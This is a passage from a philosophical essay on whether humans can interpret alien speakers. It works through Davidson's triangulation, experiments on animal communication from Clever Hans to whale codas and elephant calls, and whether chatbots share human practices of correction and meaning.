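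When only part of a language resists translation, we can describe the failure because we have translated the rest. But that translation relies on charity, which means assuming that the speakers mostly agree with us, so Davidson thinks we could never be in a position to judge that their concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours. He does not conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because he says that if we cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either.

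The argument challenges anyone who claims that a creature is saying something humans could never interpret to give a reason for thinking it is saying anything. It is less convincing as a proof that no such creature could exist. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected that people whose mental age never rose above nine could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that nothing lay beyond their grasp. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) also argues that Davidson equivocates when he infers that there are no alternative schemes from there being no untranslatable languages.

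Shane Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, applies the argument to M. Beatrice Fazi's suggestion that a large language model, which senses nothing outside itself, builds its own self-enclosed world. Denson questions whether we can sensibly distinguish that world from ours. He suggests that the model's words, however imperfectly they refer, concern the same world as our own. If he is right, the words are open to interpretation, but an interpreter would still have to work out what, if anything, each one means to the model.

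### Triangulation

Radical interpretation assumes that the speaker is talking about something the interpreter would notice too. Before the old man says "tavi", rain falls on the roof, the air inside vibrates, his eardrums move and nerves carry signals to his brain. Each of these events regularly precedes the word, so regularity alone does not determine which of them he is talking about. The interpreter chooses the rain because she notices it herself.

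In later essays, starting with *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson developed this into a condition on thought itself, which he called triangulation. An observer fixed in one place may see an object's direction but not its distance, while two observers can locate it where their lines of sight cross. Similarly, when two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, the cause they share is something in the world, such as rain, rather than the stimulation of either creature's senses. If their responses diverge, one of them may be wrong, which gives them a use for the idea of a mistake. Davidson held that no creature could have thoughts about an objective world without both this interaction and language. He therefore denied that clams and thermostats have beliefs, whereas Dennett was willing to say they do.

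So the outside method begins with observation but ends up requiring interaction. If Davidson is right, the old man's word is about rain only because he has responded to rain along with other people, and the interpreter can find this out only because she can respond to rain too. This brings back shared practice, though in a much thinner form than Winch's. Whereas voting requires a parliament and a government, triangulation requires only two creatures, an object both can notice, and reactions each can notice in the other. It does not even require common rules, since Davidson thought people could communicate without shared conventions, as when your companion calls a ketch a yawl and you still understand him.

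If this much is enough, premise 4 of the argument from shared practice becomes harder to defend, because many animals notice some of the things we notice, and some also notice when we do. But triangulation over a falling branch would help us understand meanings that concern falling branches, and perhaps no others.

Davidson's claim about thought may also be too strong, since Pettit's castaway seems able to catch her own mistakes with nobody there to respond to. But an interpreter needs shared objects whether or not Davidson is right. The rain and water interpretations fit the same 20 utterances, so the interpreter cannot choose between them until someone opens the shutters and the old man reacts to what they can both see.

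### Hacker's objection

Peter Hacker (2012), in *Two Conceptions of Language*, rejects as incoherent Davidson's claim that all understanding of other people's words is interpretation. He argues that we interpret a remark when it is unclear or can be taken in more than one way, so we must already understand it to some extent. "Olug bashu inden" has to be translated before there is anything to interpret. If every sentence needed an interpretation, he adds, we could never understand any sentence. For Hacker, understanding is an ability, not the result of a calculation. Usually we simply understand a remark and show it by what we say and do next, such as passing the salt when someone asks for it.

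Part of this disagreement is about the word "interpretation". Davidson uses it for working out what a stranger means from scratch, which Hacker would call translation. Davidson's main argument requires only that someone with a theory of what the speaker's words mean could understand the speaker, and that outside evidence could support that theory. His remark that we do "off the cuff interpretation" all the time encourages the idea that hearers silently work through such a theory, but people can have an ability without going through the steps a philosopher would use to describe it.

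Hacker's point about the regress is more damaging. The interpreter states her theory in her own language, so she must already understand that language. If she understood it only by interpreting it, she would need another language in which to do so. At least some understanding must therefore be of a different kind, the trained ability to go on that Wittgenstein described. So not *all* understanding can be interpretation from outside, though the objection does not refute the more modest claim that someone who starts outside can find out whatever a speaker means.

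Hacker also objects to explaining meaning by truth conditions. A child who doesn't know the word "purple" learns nothing from hearing that "The curtains are purple" is true if and only if the curtains are purple. This counts against using such statements to teach someone her own language, but not against the radical interpreter, since the same kind of statement about "Es regnet" is informative to someone who speaks only English.

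Orders cause more serious trouble. Hacker points out that nobody can sensibly order someone to shut a door that is already shut. An interpreter who took every utterance for a statement, and looked for conditions that held whenever people made it, might therefore translate "Shut the door!" as "The door is open", and her record of circumstances would fit that translation perfectly. Davidson says that a fuller theory would cover other attitudes to sentences, such as wanting to make them true, but the interpreter must then find out which attitude the speaker has. The 20 utterances don't rule out that the old man was telling someone to bring in the washing. To find out, she would have to see whether the others treat a person who hears "tavi" and stays in his chair as disobedient.

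## Animals: decoding signals and living alongside them

In the summer of 1904, crowds came to a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse called Hans answer questions. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for several years, much as he would have taught a child. Answering mostly by tapping his right forefoot, Hans did sums, gave the day of the week for a date, spelled words from a table of letters and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. His case seemed to refute premise 4 of the argument from shared practice, which holds that humans have no practice in common with the system they are interpreting. If a horse could learn arithmetic, and his teacher could tell him when he had got it wrong, they shared a practice.

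### What Hans was doing

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he and the psychologist Carl Stumpf tested the horse. He compared Hans's answers to the same kinds of question when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Hans tapped the right number for 98 per cent of 42 cards in the first condition, but for only 8 per cent of 49 cards in the second. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right, but 29 out of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the answers.

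Pfungst next put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could hear but not see the questioner, and 89 per cent of 56 when he could see him. He made great efforts to see the questioner but never appeared to look at the objects he was supposed to be counting.

The questioners were giving the horse, Hans, the answers without knowing it. After asking a question, they bent forward very slightly to watch his foot, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Once Pfungst noticed these movements, he could make Hans tap any number. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst kept still that long.

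Spectators had also believed they could see Hans thinking. If the questioner's head jerk came slightly late, when Hans's foot was already coming down for another tap, he pulled it back before it touched the ground, as if he had caught himself about to make a mistake. When the questioner didn't straighten up completely, Hans added a last vigorous tap with his left foot, which people took as a sign that he was sure of his answer.

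When the horse Clever Hans seemed to have second thoughts, he was responding to a late signal. Seeing a bat circle back after missing a moth is therefore not enough to conclude that it is correcting itself.

Von Osten sincerely believed that Hans could hear him say the question inwardly, and he tested this by trying to block the sound, for example with lined ear-muffs on the horse. Hans got 95 per cent of the answers wrong in 20 tests with the sound supposedly blocked, and every answer right in 28 tests without an effective block. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans often answered correctly with the muffs on. He did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even inwardly, so von Osten had unknowingly produced the failures he expected.

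Hans had nevertheless learned to respond to movements that most human observers missed. He reacted within about a third of a second, at distances of up to three and a half metres. When Pfungst stood further back than he normally did, Hans moved backwards until he had his usual view of him. Man and horse did respond to each other in a regular way, but they were not doing arithmetic. Von Osten had interpreted the taps as answers to sums, and this interpretation predicted the taps almost perfectly while he knew the answers. Its failure became apparent only when someone asked a question without knowing the answer.

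### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule against this sort of error in 1894. Morgan's canon says that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale can account for it. Morgan had watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open the garden gate by poking his head through the railings in various places until he happened to lift the latch, and then gradually getting quicker at it. A visitor who hadn't seen Tony learn this might have thought that he understood latches.

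Morgan later added that the canon allows an animal's behaviour to be explained by a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty, but people who cite the canon often forget this.

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that many scientists had made the opposite mistake. In the 1990s he coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to recognise humanlike characteristics in other animals. One of his examples was describing a kiss between two chimpanzees as "mouth-to-mouth contact". Like Weber's account of wages as pieces of metal passing from hand to hand, this description is accurate but omits what the participants are doing. De Waal argued that when two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, we should assume that similar mental processes cause the behaviour. Otherwise we have to suppose that the same behaviour evolved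 by two different routes.

This presumption is reasonable for chimpanzees and weaker for more distantly related species. It doesn't support the belief that Hans could count, since his tapping resembled human counting only because von Osten had trained him to tap. Equally, a sceptic following Morgan's canon would have looked for a simpler explanation, but could not have learned from the canon that it lay in the questioner's head movements.

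### Playing calls back

Just as Pfungst separated the horse's answers from the questioner's knowledge, someone studying wild animals has to separate a call from the circumstances in which animals normally hear it. Vervet monkeys in Amboseli, Kenya, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and other vervets respond differently to each. But a monkey that runs up a tree may have seen the leopard for itself, so the correlation between call and response does not show that the call made any difference.

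In a study published in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler therefore hid a loudspeaker and played recorded alarms when no predator was around. Leopard alarms tended to send monkeys on the ground into the trees, eagle alarms made them look up or run for cover, and snake alarms made them look at the ground around them. The researchers also varied the length and loudness of the recordings, in case the calls only expressed different amounts of fear, but the type of call still had the most effect on how the monkeys responded.

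These playbacks showed that vervets use the calls, because they act on them even when they have no other sign of danger. The playbacks are less conclusive about whether the calls refer to predators. The leopard call might mean something like "leopard" or something like "get up a tree", and the monkeys' behaviour fits both. Biologists often call such signals functionally referential, meaning that they work for listeners as if they referred to something.

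Young vervets gave eagle alarms to harmless birds and even to a falling leaf, while adults mostly kept them for dangerous birds of prey. Calling the alarm at the leaf a mistake need not be projection, since a falling leaf cannot kill a monkey and monkeys that respond to the call waste time and energy. But we get this standard by asking what the call is good for, and vervets may not apply it themselves. To find out whether they do, we would need to know how other monkeys treat a youngster that gives a false alarm.

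Playback experiments can also have two stages. In *African Elephant Alarm Calls Distinguish between Threats from Humans and Bees* (2014), Soltis, King and colleagues first played the voices of Samburu men to elephants in northern Kenya, where the Samburu and the elephants compete for water. The elephants became watchful, moved away, and rumbled, roared and trumpeted. The researchers then played recordings of these calls to elephants, which also became watchful and fled. The recordings contained no human voices, so something in the calls themselves was enough to cause alarm.

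### Sperm whale codas

More recent projects use computers to look for patterns in far larger collections of sounds. Sperm whales communicate in codas, short bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024) analysed 8,719 codas recorded from one clan in the eastern Caribbean between 2005 and 2018. They estimate that at least 60 whales made these codas.

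Earlier researchers had sorted this clan's codas into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues found that each coda combines one of 18 rhythms with one of 5 tempos. A whale may also gradually lengthen or shorten its codas over an exchange (rubato) or add an extra click at the end of a coda (ornamentation). Not every combination occurs, but at least 143 occur frequently.

The whales seem to notice these features. Overlapping codas from two whales differed in duration by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for non-overlapping codas of the same type. After one whale added an extra click, the whale following it was more likely to join in, pause or fall silent.

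The study therefore establishes structure, with some evidence that whales respond to it, but does not show what a coda means. The researchers use "context" to mean the codas around a given coda, not what the whales are doing at the time. Wittgenstein's explorer looked for a regular connection between sounds and activities, which these data were not meant to provide. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their study included no playbacks, which they consider necessary for testing any hypothesis about meaning. They also warn that playbacks could have long-term effects on a very vulnerable population.

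They call their table of rhythms and tempos a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet". Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, describe differences in click frequencies that fall into distinct categories, and argue that the whales' movements do not cause them. "Alphabet" and "vowel" are comparisons of form, but they can suggest that codas contain words. The musical terms "rubato" and "ornamentation" fit the codas just as well. Music also combines rhythms, tempos and ornaments in many ways, and people don't usually expect to translate it.

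### Elephant names

In The Conversation's *African elephants address one another with name-like calls*, elephant researchers explain that they had spent years getting to know wild elephants as individuals and had long suspected that the animals might address one another by something like names. Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) tested this in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, using low-pitched calls known as rumbles.

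The researchers first had to work out whom each elephant was calling. If only one adult had strayed from the family, for example, they assumed a contact call was for her. They then trained a program to identify the receiver from the sound alone. It was right for 27.5 per cent of 437 calls, compared with about 8 per cent for programs trained on scrambled sound measurements.

An elephant calls some companions more than others, so the program might have recognised the caller's voice and guessed the receiver from that. To rule this out, the researchers compared calls by the same elephant. Her rumbles to one companion were more like each other than like her rumbles to another companion with whom she had the same sort of relationship.

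Finally, they played calls to 17 elephants. Each heard one rumble that had been addressed to it and one that the same caller had addressed to another elephant. When the call had been addressed to them, the elephants approached the loudspeaker and answered sooner, and they called about 2.4 times as often. One elephant called eight times and walked up to the speaker after hearing the rumble addressed to her, but called once after hearing the other.

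The playbacks are better evidence than a pattern in recordings because they show that the difference between the two rumbles mattered to the elephants who heard them. A program may find differences that the animals ignore. *Female African elephant rumbles differ between populations and sympatric social groups*, for instance, describes small differences between family groups that may serve no purpose.

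Whether the rumbles contain names is less certain. In *Elephants may call each other by name* (2025), the bat researcher Yossi Yovel objects that a name should be used by more than one caller. If someone greeted one friend with "hi hi hi" and another with "hey hey hey", he says, the algorithm would probably identify "hi" and "hey" as their names. Pardo and colleagues tested for shared names by having their program identify the receivers of rumbles from elephants whose calls it had not been trained on. It was right for 1.1 per cent of calls, no better than chance. But different elephants' rumbles to the same companion were slightly more alike than their rumbles to different companions, so the question remains open.

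If each elephant had a private label for her companion, the label could work as a form of address, just as a boy comes when his grandmother calls him "pumpkin". But no third elephant could notice if she used the wrong label. A name used by the whole family would give the elephants a standard they could hold one another to, making it much more like the rules Winch had in mind.

### Do bonobos combine calls?

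Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, made claims about meaning as well as structure. They asked whether bonobos combine calls compositionally, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts. In a trivial combination the meanings add up, so a "blond dancer" is blond and dances. In a nontrivial one, such as "bad dancer", one part modifies the other. They reported that every call type occurs in at least one compositional combination, and that three combinations are nontrivial.

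Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* describes how Berthet noted some 300 details of the situation for each of about 700 recordings, including whether the caller was feeding or resting, whether another group was nearby, and how others reacted. The researchers then used a statistical method to place calls from similar circumstances close together on a map, and treated a call's position as a guide to its meaning. They translated the high hoot as "pay attention to me", the low hoot as "I am excited", and the two together as "pay attention to me, I am in distress".

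Other scientists questioned inferring what the calls meant from the circumstances in which bonobos made them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language of bonobos*, a collection of expert reactions, the psychologist Klaus Zuberbühler praised the study but pointed out that the researchers had no direct information about the calls' meanings. He said it would eventually be necessary to ask the bonobos whether they agreed with the proposed dictionary. The neuroscientist Thierry Chaminade worried that the details on the list reflected a human point of view and might not match the apes' own states of mind.

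The correlations themselves are now in doubt. Wartel, Lind and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Structure without semantics* (August 2026). The data came from 30 bonobos, with only 5 to 18 observations for each of the 19 combinations. The researchers ran the original procedure on thousands of random data sets in which calls and circumstances had no connection. About 5 per cent of these sets should have produced a significant result by chance, but 34.5 per cent did. When the random data had gaps in the same places as the real records, the figure rose to 84.3 per cent.

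They then took the real data and shuffled the labels identifying each call. If bonobos give different calls in different circumstances, the correct labels should separate the circumstances better than shuffled ones. In about 26 per cent of 10,000 shuffles, the shuffled labels did at least as well.

Bonobo calls could still have meaning despite this result. The records cover 336 features, and if most of them are unrelated to why bonobos call, they could obscure the few that are related. Wartel and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should have theoretical reasons for choosing the features. But without a reliable connection between the calls and the recorded circumstances, there is little reason to believe the English translations, such as "I am in distress", which would be projections without even a correlation to support them.

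Two calls that reliably occur together may not form a single message. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* discusses the Japanese tit, which gives an alert call followed by a call that attracts other birds. Listeners respond by mobbing a predator. They might understand the sequence as one message, or they might hear two separate messages from the same bird and infer that there is a predator to mob.

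Another bird, the southern pied babbler, approaches faster when it hears an alert before a recruitment call than when it hears the recruitment call alone, according to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*. The two-message explanation seems to predict this too, since danger is a good reason to hurry.

Playback experiments at least let researchers test their hypotheses against the animals' responses. The New York Times (2025) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees glanced only briefly towards a loudspeaker when it played either of two calls alone, but some leaped into a tree when it played the pair, as apes often do when snakes are nearby. Researchers are also looking for call combinations in other species. *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning* (Le Floch, Girard-Buttoz and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the order and repetition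 of calls matter to sooty mangabeys, a West African monkey.

### What a conversation would require

In a 2023 article on what they called the Doctor Dolittle challenge, Yovel and the biologist Oded Rechavi proposed three conditions for real two-way communication with an animal. We would have to use the animal's own signals instead of teaching it ours, and use them in several contexts, not just one such as courtship or alarm. The animal would also have to respond as it would to another member of its species.

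The vervet experiments nearly meet the first and third conditions, but only in the context of alarm. Robotic honeybees that recruit real ones by dancing are similarly limited, since the dance is about where to go.

Meeting all three conditions would be a great achievement, but it would not guarantee comprehension. A program might learn by trial and error which rumbles bring an elephant closer, calm it or make it call back, and it might keep up an exchange for hours without anyone knowing what the exchange was about. The researchers would be in much the same position as Hart's observer at the traffic signal.

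But a two-way exchange, unlike recordings, would let researchers misuse a signal on purpose. If the elephants only lost interest, we would learn little. If they repeated the rumble in its proper form, or treated the loudspeaker as they treat a calf that has called the wrong aunt, we would begin to learn what they count as a mistake.

### Smuts among the baboons

The primatologist Barbara Smuts received corrections of this kind without any equipment. She describes her fieldwork with baboons in Kenya in an essay in J. M. Coetzee's *The Lives of Animals* (1999). She had been trained to be a neutral observer whom the animals would learn to ignore. At first the baboons fled when she came too close. Later they gave her dirty looks instead, and she moved away.

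Smuts thought this was a profound change. The baboons had previously avoided her as they might any large object, but now they were telling her something and expecting a response. She also came to see that baboons don't treat ignoring an approaching baboon as neutral. They relaxed when she began to acknowledge their signals, and she gradually changed how she walked, sat and used her eyes.

Smuts also learned when to leave ahead of a storm. When rain was coming, the baboons kept feeding in the open for as long as they could before heading for shelter. For months she wanted to leave much earlier than they did, but one day she found that she just knew when it was time to go. Like Wittgenstein's successful pupil, she could now go on correctly without consulting a formula.

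By learning when she deserved such a look, Smuts was learning something about how baboons treat each other, because they also direct these looks at one another and stop when the offender makes amends. This differs from learning where to walk from an electric fence, which gives the same shock to anyone who touches it.

The comparison with von Osten is more worrying. Years of daily contact with his horse made him confident, but he was entirely wrong about what it was doing. Smuts's account is likewise one person's testimony, and nobody tested it as Pfungst tested von Osten's claims.

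Unlike Smuts, von Osten was interpreting answers in a human code he had taught, and he was unconsciously supplying them himself. The dirty looks were the baboons' own signals, and they often went against Smuts's aim of getting closer, which makes it less likely that she was projecting her own wishes onto the animals. Her claims can also be tested. For example, strangers could film her with the troop, and other experts who cannot see her could judge from a baboon's behaviour whether she has just come too close.

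### Dogs and their buttons

Some dog owners now give their dogs soundboards, sets of buttons that each play a recorded word. In *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses*, Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024) tested whether dogs respond to the words or only to their owners' behaviour. The team's affiliations include FluentPet, which sells such buttons.

In the first experiment, researchers visited 30 dogs at home. They covered the relevant buttons with coloured stickers and told the experimenter only which colour to press. She wore headphones playing music so that she could not hear the word, and the owner sat nearby in a sleep mask and headphones. The design resembled Pfungst's, since nobody in the room with the dog knew which word it had heard. The people who later scored the dogs' behaviour watched videos with the humans blacked out. In the second experiment, 29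 other owners tested their own dogs. They knew the word, but they wore mirrored sunglasses and were told not to interact with the dog for a minute afterwards.

After a word for play, the odds that a dog would direct its behaviour at its toys were about seven times the average across the three kinds of word (play, going outside and food). After a word for going outside, the odds that it would direct its behaviour at the door rose by about as much. The estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for play could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 56 times the average. Words for food had no clear effect, perhaps because the dogs had already eaten or did not expect a meal at that hour.

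The results show that dogs can connect a few words with what usually follows, without cues from a person who knows the word. This is evidence about how well dogs understand us, but to judge whether we understand them, we need to know what they mean when they press the buttons themselves.

In *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations*, Bastos, Houghton and colleagues (2024) analysed 194,901 occasions, reported by owners through an app, on which 152 dogs pressed one or more buttons. The dogs did not press at random, and they were not simply copying their owners. Some pairs, such as food and play, came up more often than chance would predict, although every dog had a different button layout. The researchers acknowledge that owners may have been more likely to report presses that seemed interesting, and they do not claim that the words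 mean the same thing to the dogs as to the owners.

A soundboard makes projection very easy, because the owner chooses the word and records it in her own voice before the dog presses a button. If the dog steps on the "love you" button, the owner hears "love you", whatever the dog wanted.

The "outside" button is different because the owner can act on her interpretation and see what happens. She opens the door, and the dog goes out. If the dog stays inside and presses another button, she has reason to think she misunderstood. The dog has no comparable way to reject her reading of "love you". She will probably respond with a hug, and a dog that wanted a biscuit may well accept it.

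### A thin shared practice

Some interactions between humans and animals come close to a shared practice. A man and his dog are playing tug-of-war, and the dog's teeth catch his hand. He yelps and drops the rope. The dog waits, then picks up the rope, offers it to him and holds it more gently. On another day the man pulls too hard, and the dog lets go and walks off until he coaxes it back. Each stopped the game because of what the other did, and each changed his behaviour so that it could continue.

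A psychologist could describe all this as conditioning. Biting made the game stop, so the dog bites less. Winch took that view of the dog with the sugar on its nose. Hans and his questioners also adjusted to one another without sharing any rule of arithmetic.

The description in terms of conditioning may be true, but it does not settle the matter, since children also learn their first rules through other people's reactions. Evidence that the dog treats a nip as a fault within the game would favour the richer description. For instance, it might respond differently when the man stops because of a bite and when he stops to answer the telephone. Many owners would confidently say that dogs do, but that claim needs a controlled test.

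If such activities count, premise 4 is false for dogs and for baboons who live around people, but only to a limited extent. The shared activity concerns distance, food, play and going out, and understanding gained there does not automatically extend to the rest of the animal's life. Stoeger and Baotic (2021), in *Operant control and call usage learning in African elephants*, found that 13 elephants could produce calls on a trainer's command. In the six whose rumbles they compared, the rumbles given on command had a different structure from those given in social situations. A trainer who knew only the rumbles given on command might share a reliable routine with the elephants and still know little about how they talk to each other.

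Living with people can draw an ape further into human practices. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people, responded differently to "put oil in tomato" and "put tomato in oil", though he had trouble with more complex grammar. His keepers could tell from his actions whether he had understood, and could show him what they meant if he had not. But he was learning their practice, so we can't infer from his success how well anyone would understand bonobos who had grown up in the forest.

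### Can a machine translate for us?

In *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, Sandis argues that this difference makes machine translation of animal sounds misguided. He thinks that only someone in the grip of a philosophical theory would deny that a dog has some grasp of certain concepts, and that animals may also have concepts we lack. His reason is that "to share a concept is to share a form of life", together with the everyday practices that belong to it.

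He compares the buttons with Wittgenstein's account of how children learn to say that they are in pain. Children already cry when they hurt themselves, and adults teach them words to use instead. Similarly, a dog that used to scratch at the door now presses the "outside" button, and we understand the press because we already understood the scratching.

This comparison suggests a strong argument against translating wild animals' calls from recordings alone. To translate a whale's coda into an English sentence, we would already have to know what the whale was doing when it produced the coda, and a collection of clicks does not contain that information. Some people hope to avoid this problem with a technique from human translation, in which a program matches two languages without a dictionary by comparing how words pattern together in each. The technique works for French and English largely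 because their speakers lead similar lives and talk about similar things. Applied to codas, it could produce fluent English even if whales do not talk about things at all.

The decoders' best reply is that recordings are only their starting point. Sharma and colleagues want a description of the codas so that they can design playbacks and find out how whales respond. An interpreter who does this is no longer just assigning meanings from outside, because the animals' responses can prove her wrong. She also does not need to share the animal's whole form of life. Sandis himself accepts that we share basic needs with other animals, so even a talking lion would not baffle us completely. Elephants who have lost sight of each other call out, for example, as people do. A vervet's leopard alarm is about something a person nearby also has good reason to notice, so monkey and observer can respond to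 the same object, as Davidson's triangulation requires.

The reply works best for signals like these, where the animal's concerns overlap with ours and we can watch what it does next. Sperm whales exchange many of their codas at the surface between long dives, when an observer may find nothing comparable to a leopard, an open door or a missing companion to explain them. Researchers could play a coda to the whales and record the answer, but to know whether it made sense to them, they would need to find out how whales respond when another whale's coda makes no sense.

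## Conversational AI: our words without our life

A user who wonders whether she has misunderstood a chatbot can ask it in English, whereas researchers might need years at sea to learn how whales respond to a senseless coda. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, AI systems that developers train on enormous quantities of human writing. They reverse the case of Wittgenstein's lion, which has no words but has a life we can partly recognise, including hunger and cubs. A language model has our words without ever having been hungry or been a child.

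Premise 4 of the argument from shared practice is that humans and the system share no activity in which each could correct the other. Chatbots seem to refute this every day. Suppose a woman asks one to shorten a condolence letter, and it cuts a line about the dead man's bad parking. She replies that the line was the whole point. The chatbot restores it and adds that she has spelled the widow's name two ways. Each has corrected the other by standards that anyone who writes letters would recognise.

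Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot took part in writing the letter or only produced the kind of words a participant would write. The answer matters to an interpreter because, if the words mean nothing to the model, no fact would make a reader right to find tact in the restored line.

### Learning to talk without growing up

In December 2022, when ChatGPT was new, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, made an influential case against participation. His paper, *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next word of a text. When we ask who first walked on the Moon and the model answers "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked which words would probably follow ours in the mass of published writing. Winch had similarly argued that someone could know how likely each Chinese word is to occur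 without understanding Chinese.

Infants learn to talk differently, by interacting with people who already speak and with the things around them. Two people who disagree about whether a shop is open can walk down the road and look. Shanahan thought that a bare language model could do none of this, though he allowed that a larger system built around one might come closer.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring from a model's training to predict words that predicting words is all it does. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. Developers also train chatbots on sample conversations and on people's rankings of their answers. Nor does knowing what a process rewards tell us everything it produces, since natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving offspring and some of their descendants can do algebra.

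Shanahan's contrast is also about how models came to use words, whereas premise 4 is about what they can take part in now. Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp that produced an exact physical copy of a man. This copy, Swampman, was never an infant and learned nothing from anyone, yet he would talk just as the man did. Davidson denied that Swampman could mean anything by his words. But Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, notes that it arguably counts against a theory if it leaves Swampman without thoughts. Eklund adds that Swampman seems to think because he is so much like us, and models are not. The case therefore suggests that a speaker could do without a childhood, but not that a language model has everything else a speaker needs.

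In 2023 Shanahan and two co-authors compared chatbots to actors improvising a part, and illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it chooses an object, say a teapot, and answers every question with the teapot in mind. A chatbot can answer just as consistently without having chosen anything. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, and all of them may fit its earlier answers. An interpreter who asks which object the chatbot had in mind at the third question is then asking about something that does not exist. This is less of a problem for systems that write out their reasoning before they reply, because they can write down "teapot" at the start.

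By 2025 Shanahan was calling such systems highly proficient language users. He was now asking whether any conception of consciousness could fit an entity without a body, and he found that trying to answer stretched the language of consciousness to breaking point.

Harry Collins, a sociologist whose answers some physicists could not tell from a colleague's, gives a more specific account of what models lack. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) hold that knowledge is the achievement of societies and groups, not of individuals. They say neural networks have come much closer than earlier kinds of AI to being embedded in human society. But models learn from what people have written, while experts at the edge of a field settle many questions by talking to each other.

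Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the orthodox design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that the style was wrong in ways they could not fully explain. A reader with only the text could easily have taken the paper seriously.

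Collins and Thorne also discuss variants of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. Suppose, to take an invented variant, that the doors are glass and the contestant has already picked the one with the prize. Switching would lose the prize, but a model might still recommend it because the wording is so close to that of the famous puzzle. In 2023 ChatGPT failed Colin Fraser's trick version of the problem, but about a year later models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to what people had since written about the trick, or to developers' corrections, and not to better reasoning. They then made up a new version, on which a panel of models and a panel of humans gave starkly different answers. They expect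 models to catch up on that one too.

Their expectation makes the explanation hard to test, since someone who thinks models are getting better at reasoning would expect the same. A more informative test would be to keep some variants unpublished and see whether newer models do better on those too.

If Collins and Thorne are right about where models get their knowledge, whether premise 4 holds depends on the practice, even for a single model. Writing a letter of condolence is a settled practice with an immense written record, unlike deciding which new physics paper is worth an afternoon's reading.

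### Taking the answers at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025) think the debate has started in the wrong place. *Going Whole Hog* begins with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a request for the capital of France. It then adds assumptions about how mental states are connected, for example that something that answers a question must have understood it, presumably has beliefs about the subject, and is trying to do something by replying. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and knowledge.

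Cappelen and Dever accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first is arguing that because a model is autocomplete, it is *just* autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The second is treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans are mindless because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

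Visitors to von Osten's courtyard also thought that they could simply see a horse answering questions, but observation alone did not show what Hans was responding to. Chatbots pass the test that exposed Hans, since they regularly give correct answers that the questioner does not know. A critic can still fairly ask for the equivalent of Pfungst's blinders before accepting "it understood the question" as a datum. Millière and Buckner ask for something similar when they say that models can be right for the wrong reasons and recommend novel questions and controlled conditions.

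In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models meet the conditions set by existing theories of mind. They are confident that models have internal representations of the world, mainly because of research on models' internal workings. They are much less sure whether models have dispositions to act, and therefore whether they have beliefs and desires in the full sense. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

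An interpreter needs that stability more than she needs the representations. Suppose a chatbot advises a traveller to take the train because flying is bad for the climate, but recommends the flight, without mentioning the climate, when he slightly rephrases the question. The chatbot may well represent trains, planes and carbon dioxide accurately, but the interpreter could not say that concern for the climate was its reason for recommending the train. Similarly, a historian could not explain why Caesar crossed the Rubicon if rewording the Senate's letter would have kept him in Gaul.

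In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues call it a misconception to see models primarily as agents. They compare models to writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, a reader who is moved by the chatbot's letter does comprehend the many people who have written to widows. Weber took a similar view of machines. The view works well for a single letter, but it is harder to apply to a system that works on a task for days and changes its plans along the way, since none of the people whose writing it learned from had those plans.

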